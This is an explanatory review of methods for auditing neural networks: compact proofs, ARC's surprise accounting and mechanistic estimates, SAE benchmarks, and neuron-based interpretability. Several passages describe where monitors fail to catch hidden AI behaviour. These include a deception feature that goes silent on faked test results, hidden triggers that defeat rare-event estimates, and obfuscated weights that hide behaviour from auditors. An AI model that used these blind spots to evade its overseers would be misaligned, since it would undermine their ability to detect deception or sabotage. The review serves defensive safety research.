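Each theorem has the form "this network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b". A proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, together with a record of that calculation for one network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

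The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists (about 16.8 million). It gives the exact accuracy but takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations (about 140 trillion). At the other extreme, an empty proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%.

Anything useful in between requires some knowledge of how the networks work. Gross and colleagues found that the order of the list hardly matters. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

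Because the head's output is a weighted average, a much shorter proof is possible. One example is the list 12, 7, 50, 31. Roughly speaking, if the network is right on every list that combines 50 and the final 31 with copies of only one of the other numbers, it must be right on this list too. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

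Even shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as interchangeable and assume the worst about which ones appear. They also take the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can make the bound much looser. Suppose two parts contribute 0 and 10 on one input, and 10 and 0 on another. The total is always 10, but bounding each part separately means assuming 0 from both. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem with a "mean+diff trick", which moves the predictable portion of one quantity into the other before taking the worst cases. The trick works because they know which quantities barely vary.

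| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with the trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, so the gain between them comes from using more knowledge of the network.

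### Does a shorter proof mean a truer explanation?

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds.

To separate faithfulness from length, they looked at proofs that simplify the network's table of attention scores. In the simplified table, attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it, apart from a constant factor. This simplification is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and where it was more accurate, the same kind of proof gave a tighter bound. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, its accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

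Across all the strategies, the relationship reversed, and proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that using more understanding means compressing more, which causes more loss in a network that can't be compressed losslessly. A tighter bound is therefore evidence of a more faithful explanation when the proofs are equally long. A shorter proof with a looser bound could reflect either a better explanation or a cruder one.

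These guarantees are also weaker than an auditor might hope. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million lists. Someone could check the lists that the proof doesn't cover by running the network on them, but a language model would have far too many uncovered inputs to check this way. The theorem also needs a formal definition of good behavior, which is easy to write for finding the largest number in a list, but nobody has a comparable definition of deception.

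### Errors that cancel in the network but not in the proof

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a description that keeps only that pattern is nearly exact. To save operations, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them. The parts they left out were small and looked like random noise.

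These leftovers mostly cancel in the actual product, but a proof that avoids the full multiplication has to assume they might all reinforce one another. The sum of 10,000 random choices of +1 or −1 usually lies within 200 of zero, but the worst case is 10,000. Similarly, the provable limit on the error in the attention table was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the theorem useless.

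Gross and colleagues call these *structureless errors*, and they suspect there is often no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, some explanations are short and accurate but can't be turned into short proofs. An auditor who accepted only proofs would have to reject them.

Longer inputs are less of a problem. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. Deeper networks are harder, because errors pass from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. The proof limits the error at each layer l by

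error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, the proof would have to allow an early error to grow 59,000-fold, even if it never does. In experiments on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

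Much of the new error arises because features interact. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total input from features, so treating the features one at a time could not give the layer's output. Even if an explanation meets the condition of independent additivity, the network's next step can still depend on how the features combine. Penalizing interactions during training made the explanation easier to use in a proof by raising the strongest feature's share to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction loss rose by about 20%.

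Another option is to prove less, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They certify that statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, hold for all small changes to a single input. An auditor can then rely on a finding about that input and very similar ones, but a hidden trigger may be far from any input the auditor examines.

### Estimating instead of proving

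The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that provable guarantees will ever be workable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it's hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the natural estimate if no one knows of a pattern in them.

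A *heuristic explanation* also treats the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and the estimate changes when someone does. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applied this reasoning to a network that finds the largest number in a list. The method follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. According to ARC, its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

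The estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate, because an undiscovered connection could make them badly wrong. A deliberately hidden behavior might depend on such a connection.

### Surprise accounting

ARC needed a way to grade explanations that aren't proofs. Its method, *surprise accounting*, adds up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

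The surprise of the explanation counts the facts about the network that just happen to be true. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the network's behavior still seems once we know those facts. The first corresponds to a proof's length and the second to the looseness of its bound, but we can add the two surprises because both are measured in bits.

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The top and bottom halves each combine the same eight true-or-false inputs through seven gates, and a final gate joins the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

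Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits.

An observer might notice that the final gate is an OR. Stating this fact takes 1 bit, since the gate could equally well have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise.

The observer might next compare the NOT gates in the two halves. For each of the eight wires that carry the inputs, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs of wires, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. These 15 facts take 15 bits to state. Given these facts, the halves are slightly more likely to disagree, so the chance that both are FALSE falls from 25% to about 21.9%.

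Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation. Swapping ANDs with ORs and reversing the inputs reverses a circuit's output (De Morgan's laws), so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR must be TRUE as well.

| Facts pointed out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total (bits) |
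|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A better explanation is unlikely, because the circuit's designer made a random top half and then added a reversed copy of it. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

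The pattern of NOT gates accounts for 15 of the final 23 bits, yet noticing it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that kept only facts with an immediate benefit could easily discard it. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to find explanations by gradient descent, which works by small improvements.

Surprise accounting resembles MDL, but it grades explanations of a given circuit, while MDL selects a model for a set of data. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, the shortest model is "output TRUE". It fits perfectly but doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. Someone who had tested only 100 inputs could propose the same model, and it would be just as short if the circuit output FALSE on an untested input. The 23-bit explanation is based on the gates, so it also covers untested inputs.

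The bit counts still depend on how likely we assume each option was beforehand. For example, the final OR takes 1 bit only if we assume that AND and OR were equally likely. Nobody has found a standard set of such assumptions for circuits or networks. MDL has the same problem with the choice of language.

### Explaining rare bad events

The circuit example starts from a fact that someone has already checked on every input. An auditor usually has only a sample, such as a million test runs without sabotage. The auditor could look for the least surprising explanation of why sabotage is rare, then use it to estimate the rate of sabotage.

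Suppose we know only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, which allows up to two exceptions. Counted the same way, this weaker fact has a total surprise of about 241 bits with no explanation and about 95 bits with an explanation that uses only the final OR. The 23-bit explanation still has the lowest total, and it shows that there are no exceptions.

A language model is unlikely to be so convenient. Covering a one-in-a-million behavior does little to improve an explanation of the model's average loss, just as covering a rare feature does little to improve an SAE. One proposal is to start by explaining the average loss, then adjust that explanation under an objective that focuses on the rare inputs.

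ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what such an explanation could achieve. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we understand the model well enough to know the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate this from about three million samples, while seeing the event directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

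The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger makes them all hold on the same prompts, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, even though each condition holds just as often as before. An explanation that left out the trigger would be shorter and would still match the frequency of each condition. An auditor who wants to use such an estimate in a safety case therefore needs evidence that nobody has missed a connection between the conditions.

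### From toy networks to frontier models

ARC now concentrates on *mechanistic estimates*, which are predictions of a network's average behavior deduced from its structure. It compares them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling.

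ARC expects an algorithm to use these explanations, so people need not be able to read them. It expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Compactness then means only that the explanation is not much larger than the network.

Even very small networks are difficult to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully explained a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers, with a total surprise of about 40 bits. From the network's weights, they deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters.

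ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 parameters that handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It worked out roughly what 5 of the network's 16 neurons do. Several of these track the largest number so far while ignoring one position. ARC used this idea to build a different network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But it could not use the idea to estimate the original network's accuracy well, so the explanation is incomplete by ARC's own standard. A readable and apparently correct account of some parts of a network may predict very little about the whole.

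ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. Its method starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates approximate statistics, such as averages and correlations, for each layer in turn. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error of under 30%.

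The method relies on the weights being random. Training can make complicated relationships between neurons important, so the method would need an explanation to identify which ones to track. ARC's best guess is that this explanation should be some kind of compression of the weights, but they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial case. They also have only preliminary ideas for handling real prompts, whose distribution has no formula.

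Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, an auditor who received only the finished model could not find a hidden behavior through any practical analysis of the weights. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, as each new structure appears. This would require the developer's cooperation.

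Explanations of this kind are still far from possible for frontier models. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that we can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given type of math problem, but cannot predict that rate by analyzing how the model works. The director thinks good explanations of such behavior very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

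## Comparisons across many sparse autoencoders

Even without proofs or reliable estimates for large models, researchers can score many explanations of the same model on several criteria and check whether the rankings agree. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit this kind of study because a team can train hundreds of them on the same activations while varying only the design, the dictionary size or the number of active features.

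For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used seven designs, dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Two of SAEBench's eight metrics are loss recovered and the auto-interpretation score. The other six start from a concept the researchers chose in advance, and several use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations.

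| Metric | Procedure | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Predict a labeled concept, such as the language of a text, from one feature | High accuracy |
| Feature absorption | Look for cases where the main feature for a concept stays silent and others take its place | Few such cases |
| RAVEL | Copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model puts Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |
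| Unlearning | Suppress features that are active on hazardous biology text | The model fails biology questions and still answers others |
| Spurious correlation removal | Delete the features for an irrelevant trait from a biased probe | The probe relies on the right trait |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Delete the features for one category, such as dentists | Only the probe for dentists gets worse |

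For spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns gender. They then delete the 20 features most closely tied to gender and test the probe on a balanced set. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, and a probe trained on balanced data would reach 95%, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.6.

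### Where the rankings part

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss for a given L0. The Matryoshka design came fifth of seven, so anyone choosing by that plot would have rejected it. But at the usual L0 values of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

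The plot was more useful for identifying a bad design. The original ReLU SAE recovered the least loss and also scored worst on absorption, RAVEL and both deletion tests. However, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at single-feature probing. The ranking also depended on the model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly.

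Dictionary size divided the criteria more clearly. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, fidelity (measured by loss recovered) and readability (measured by auto-interpretation scores) generally improved for every design. But the larger dictionaries were worse at separating concepts. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations. Descriptions also got longer. By the formula in *Interpretability as Compression*, with 7 bits for each strength, an active feature takes about 19 bits to describe in the smallest of these dictionaries and 23 in the largest.

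No value of L0 was best on every metric. A lower L0 often made features easier to read, while a higher one improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

The auto-interpretation score also has a narrower useful range for comparing SAEs than its full scale. For each feature, the judge sees ten random passages and four from text that activates the feature. A judge that always answered "no" would be right on about ten of the 14 and score 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues note that scores of this type often fail to distinguish between designs.

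### How a general feature goes silent

An SAE with a feature for "animal other than a bird" shows *feature absorption*, which can happen whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a network adds the direction (1, 0) to an activation when a text involves deception, and also adds (0, 1) when the deception is faking a test result. Every faked test is a deception, so the activation is (1, 0) for other deceptions, (1, 1) for faked tests, and never (0, 1).

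The natural dictionary has a "deception" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "faked test" feature with direction (0, 1). On a faked test, both fire with strength 1. The reconstruction is exact, L0 is 2, and the strengths add up to 2.

If the direction of "faked test" is instead (0.71, 0.71), this one feature also supplies the deception part. On a faked test it fires with strength 1.41 while "deception" stays at zero. The reconstruction is still exact, but L0 is 1 and the strengths add up to only 1.41. The encoder can easily do this by making "deception" fire with strength ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for other deceptions and 0 for faked tests.

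Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them, and it favors the one in which the "deception" feature doesn't fire on faked tests. A monitor that raises an alarm when this feature fires would miss them all. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help, because the feature's activation on those tests is exactly zero.

The usual scores would not reveal the hole, because reconstruction is perfect and the code has become sparser. The description "text about deception" would also keep its high auto-interpretation score, because the judge sees only two kinds of passages: those that activate the feature and those chosen at random. If one passage in 100 involves deception and 5% of those are about faked tests, only about one in 200 sets of ten random passages would include a faked test.

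The information is still in the code, and an auditor who watched both features would catch everything, but they would have to know which features had absorbed "deception". In real SAEs, the general feature often fires weakly instead of not firing at all, and several other features carry the rest of the signal.

Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption using the first letters of words, because this requires a concept that can be checked on every token. They train a probe on the full activations to detect each letter, find the SAE feature or features that detect it best, and examine words that the probe gets right. When these main features supply less of the letter's signal than the activation contains, the score is the share that comes from other features. If the main features supply 0.2 and others supply 0.6, the score is 0.75. The published settings count any other feature that contributes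 at all, so some of the score may come from incidental overlap. Differences between SAEs are therefore more informative than absolute scores.

Karvonen and colleagues found that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka led by 30–40% on absorption and on removing spurious correlations. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, and a small core of features has to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If "deception" is in the core and "faked test" is not, the core reconstructs poorly when "deception" fails to fire on a faked test, and training corrects the error. The trade-off is slightly worse reconstruction overall. An auditor relying on general features should probably accept that, although absorption was measured on first-letter features, and the rates for a concept like deception could be quite different.

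### Do readable SAEs steer better?

Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, which should push the output toward the feature's concept. Auditors could use steering to test a causal claim. For example, if a feature represents deception, strengthening it should make the model more deceptive.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared readability with usefulness for steering across 90 SAEs. They trained one for every combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity, all with dictionaries of about 16,000 features. For each SAE, a language model gave auto-interpretation scores to 1,000 features, and the researchers picked 100 of these at random for steering.

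The steered model answered ten ordinary instructions with the feature added at six strengths. Wang and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that ignores the concept scores zero even if it is fluent.

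To compare the two rankings they used *Kendall's tau*. Take any two SAEs. The pair agrees if the more readable one also steers better, and disagrees if it steers worse. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 4,005 possible pairs of the 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298, which means the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for tau runs from 0.16 to 0.42, or from about 58% to 71% of pairs.

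A developer who chose the more readable of two SAEs would therefore pick the worse one for steering about a third of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from how readability is scored. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) built a readability score that doesn't use a language-model judge. They ran pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject through a model and looked for features that responded very differently to the two stories, or unusually to the subject. Across 48 SAEs, their score and SAEBench's ranked 70% of pairs of SAEs the same way. Agreement rose to 77% when they added a penalty for having many active features, but they tuned the penalty's weight on the same SAEs, so 77% is probably optimistic. The two readability scores thus agree only somewhat more often than readability agrees with steering.

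Wang and colleagues also calculated tau separately at each level of sparsity, with 15 SAEs in each group.

| L0 (approximate) | Tau | Pairs that agree | Probability of a value this far from zero by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.85 |

The link looks strong for the sparsest SAEs and seems to reverse at an L0 of 520, but 15 SAEs is a very small sample. If readability and steering were unrelated, tau would still fall between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases. Wang and colleagues label these ranges confidence intervals, but they are centered on zero, not on the estimates. Only the value at an L0 of 50 lies outside its range, so the apparent reversal could easily be noise.

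Tau averaged 0.17 over the six groups, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Part of the overall link between readability and steering may therefore exist because sparser SAEs do better on both. Each group also mixes three models, and differences between the models could account for some of the remaining link. When the SAEs were grouped by design, tau ranged from 0.42 for JumpReLU to −0.20 for Gated SAEs, again with few SAEs in each group.

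Most features steered badly, and the average scores for the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues tried to find the better features by strengthening one at a time and measuring how much more or less concentrated the model's next-token probabilities became. Keeping the features with the largest change in either direction raised the average score from about 0.15 to 0.34.

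They then found a tau of −0.07 between an SAE's readability and its gain from this selection, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. They conclude that the link between readability and usefulness vanishes among the features that steer best. The calculation supports a narrower claim, because it compares the percentage improvement in steering with the readability of the whole SAE, not of the selected features. If that percentage is unrelated to readability, SAEs that were more readable and steered better before selection will still tend to steer better after it. To settle the question, someone would have to score the readability of the selected features.

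### Against methods that need no SAE

Even the best SAE can be worse than a much simpler tool. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods in *AxBench*, the benchmark from which Wang and colleagues took their steering score, and found that SAEs were not competitive at steering models or detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to take the average activation on texts with the concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and use the result as a direction.

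In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes under conditions that might favor SAEs: very few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. A probe that uses a short list of meaningful features should have an advantage in these conditions because it has fewer ways to fit noise. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes and choosing the best for each task gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary probes alone.

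Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted that data well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

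Ordinary probes have two advantages that help explain these results. They take in the whole activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and they can use any direction in it. In the example of the faked tests, a probe along (1, 0) outputs 1 for every deception, even if an SAE feature has absorbed part of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of their own tasks.

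But a probe needs labeled examples, so an auditor can only train one for a behavior that someone has already thought of. An SAE provides its features before anyone knows what to look for. The comparisons with probes are therefore good evidence about how useful SAEs are for monitoring known problems, but much weaker evidence about how useful they are for finding unknown ones.

### Changing what training preserves

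One response to these results is to train SAEs to preserve the information a probe could use, as well as to reduce squared error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a second penalty to the usual reconstruction error. This penalty measures how much the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations differ from those of probes refitted to the reconstructions, averaged over many random targets.

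The extra penalty changes how much it costs to leave out a direction in which activations vary. If s is the variation along that direction, summed over a batch of activations, and r is a constant that limits the size of the probe's weights, the costs in a simplified version of the problem are:

squared-error cost = s

probe cost = (s / (s + r))²

With r = 1, directions with s = 100 and s = 4 have squared-error penalties in the ratio 25 to 1. Their probe penalties are 0.98 and 0.64, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1, so the weaker direction counts for much more, relative to the stronger one, than under squared error. But a very faint direction, with s = 0.001, has a probe penalty of about 0.000001, so it counts for even less relative to the strong directions than under squared error. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would probably be this faint.

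Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, with the SAEs in each pair identical except for the new penalty. The penalty reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6–11.4%, with about the same L0 and no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Two SAEs can score about the same on both standard measures while one preserves noticeably more of what a probe can read. About two-thirds of random targets were clearly easier to predict with the new SAEs, but roughly one in ten was clearly harder.

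The gain did not carry over to every use. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original's than with standard SAEs, but its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a test where it must identify which of two people receives something. The probes in the penalty adapt to each reconstruction, while the later layers of the network cannot. In a single pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features also did slightly worse with the new penalty. An auditor could weight the penalty toward chosen targets. In a test on synthetic data, this reduced the disagreement on those targets by about a quarter without visibly worsening reconstruction.

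Training an SAE on a narrower range of text can improve both fidelity and readability. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than public SAEs of the same size trained on general text. People and language models both found that the features matched clinical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas a general SAE uses much of its dictionary for frequent but uninformative tokens.

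They explain this by saying that a general dictionary has too few features to cover every concept. They cite an earlier finding at Anthropic that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, although an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. This is worrying for a safety case because someone who searched that SAE for one of the missing boroughs would wrongly infer that the model had no concept of it. A medical SAE fills in such gaps for medicine, but the auditor has to know in advance to look there.

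### Back to single neurons

The case for returning to single neurons is a useful test of the four criteria because neurons do well on some and badly on others. A neuron's contribution to its layer's output is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers in the network's weights, so an auditor with those weights needs no learned dictionary. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up exactly to the layer's output, so a full list of them has no reconstruction error.

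But the full list is far too long to read, so Tigges and colleagues tested how much of it they could drop in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The shortened list is no longer exact, but they dropped neurons in every layer at once, which is a harder test than replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction.

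By the same formula as for SAEs, with 7 bits for each strength, describing 320 of 4,096 neurons takes about 6,080 bits per token in each layer, not counting the bits that identify the experts. An SAE with 65,000 features and an L0 of 100 would take about 2,300 bits. The comparison is rough because the figures describe different objects with different errors, but it suggests that neurons give the longer description.

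Scale makes the problem worse because someone reading the explanation has to deal with more neurons, even if they are a smaller share of the model's total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed on a token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons per token.

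Neurons look much better on readability, at least with recent tools. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

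Shone and Dunlap instead measured how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both when the model retrieves the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it retrieves the name of the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of when that neuron fires doesn't mention John, so anyone who judged the neuron by it would miss the one thing the two uses have in common.

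These results seem to conflict with SAEBench, where SAE features had significantly higher auto-interpretation scores than neurons. The studies used different models, and the tools for writing descriptions had improved. SAEBench used GPT-4o mini to describe and judge features, while Tigges and colleagues let AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. A readability score depends on who writes the description as well as what is described, so some of the SAEs' earlier advantage may have come from weak descriptions of neurons.

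Even good descriptions lose information about a neuron. Using the agents' descriptions, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was easy because the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also removed neurons and replaced them with activations simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage for strong activations. The descriptions were much more useful for recognizing a neuron's typical inputs than for replacing the neuron.

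testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that how interpretable neurons look depends on which text researchers use, while the field set out to anticipate what models do in unfamiliar situations. The 2.9% figure has this limitation, since it is an average, and the shortened list could leave out a rare trigger just as an SAE could.

An accurate explanation of how a model stores a fact may have to be long. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A reader can understand each neuron, but a short list of them would leave out part of the fact. An auditor who checked only the few strongest neurons could wrongly conclude that the model no longer stored the fact.

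*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. An auditor who has such examples will generally do better to train a classifier. Otherwise, the auditor can start with neurons, which require neither labels nor a dictionary. The resulting description may be long, but that is manageable if an AI agent does most of the reading.

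## Control experiments with random networks and rival explanations

Comparing tools shows which scores higher, but not what score to expect when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In the standard analysis, spots in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

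*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for research on networks. A researcher runs the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and checks whether the analysis still produces an explanation. In the paper's demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal signals correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

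Suppose 90% of the features from a trained network pass a readability test, and 88% of the features from a random network do. If a feature passes, the odds that it reflects something learned rise by about 2% (90/88 ≈ 1.02). The test therefore provides almost no evidence of understanding, even though a 90% pass rate looks impressive by itself.

### Random values in the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model intact and puts random values in the SAE. The paper compares fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The table gives results for one design on Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 features and an L0 of 160. Random guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. Causal editing is the SAEBench test of whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

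| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Feature directions, apart from limited movement | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Feature directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Weights that determine what each feature responds to | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

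The soft-frozen SAE had an average auto-interpretation score of 0.88, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.90, on a test where guessing would give 0.5. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, but the table supports a weaker claim. Their headline figures use the best restricted version for each test, and no single version does well on every test. Across several models, layers and designs, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

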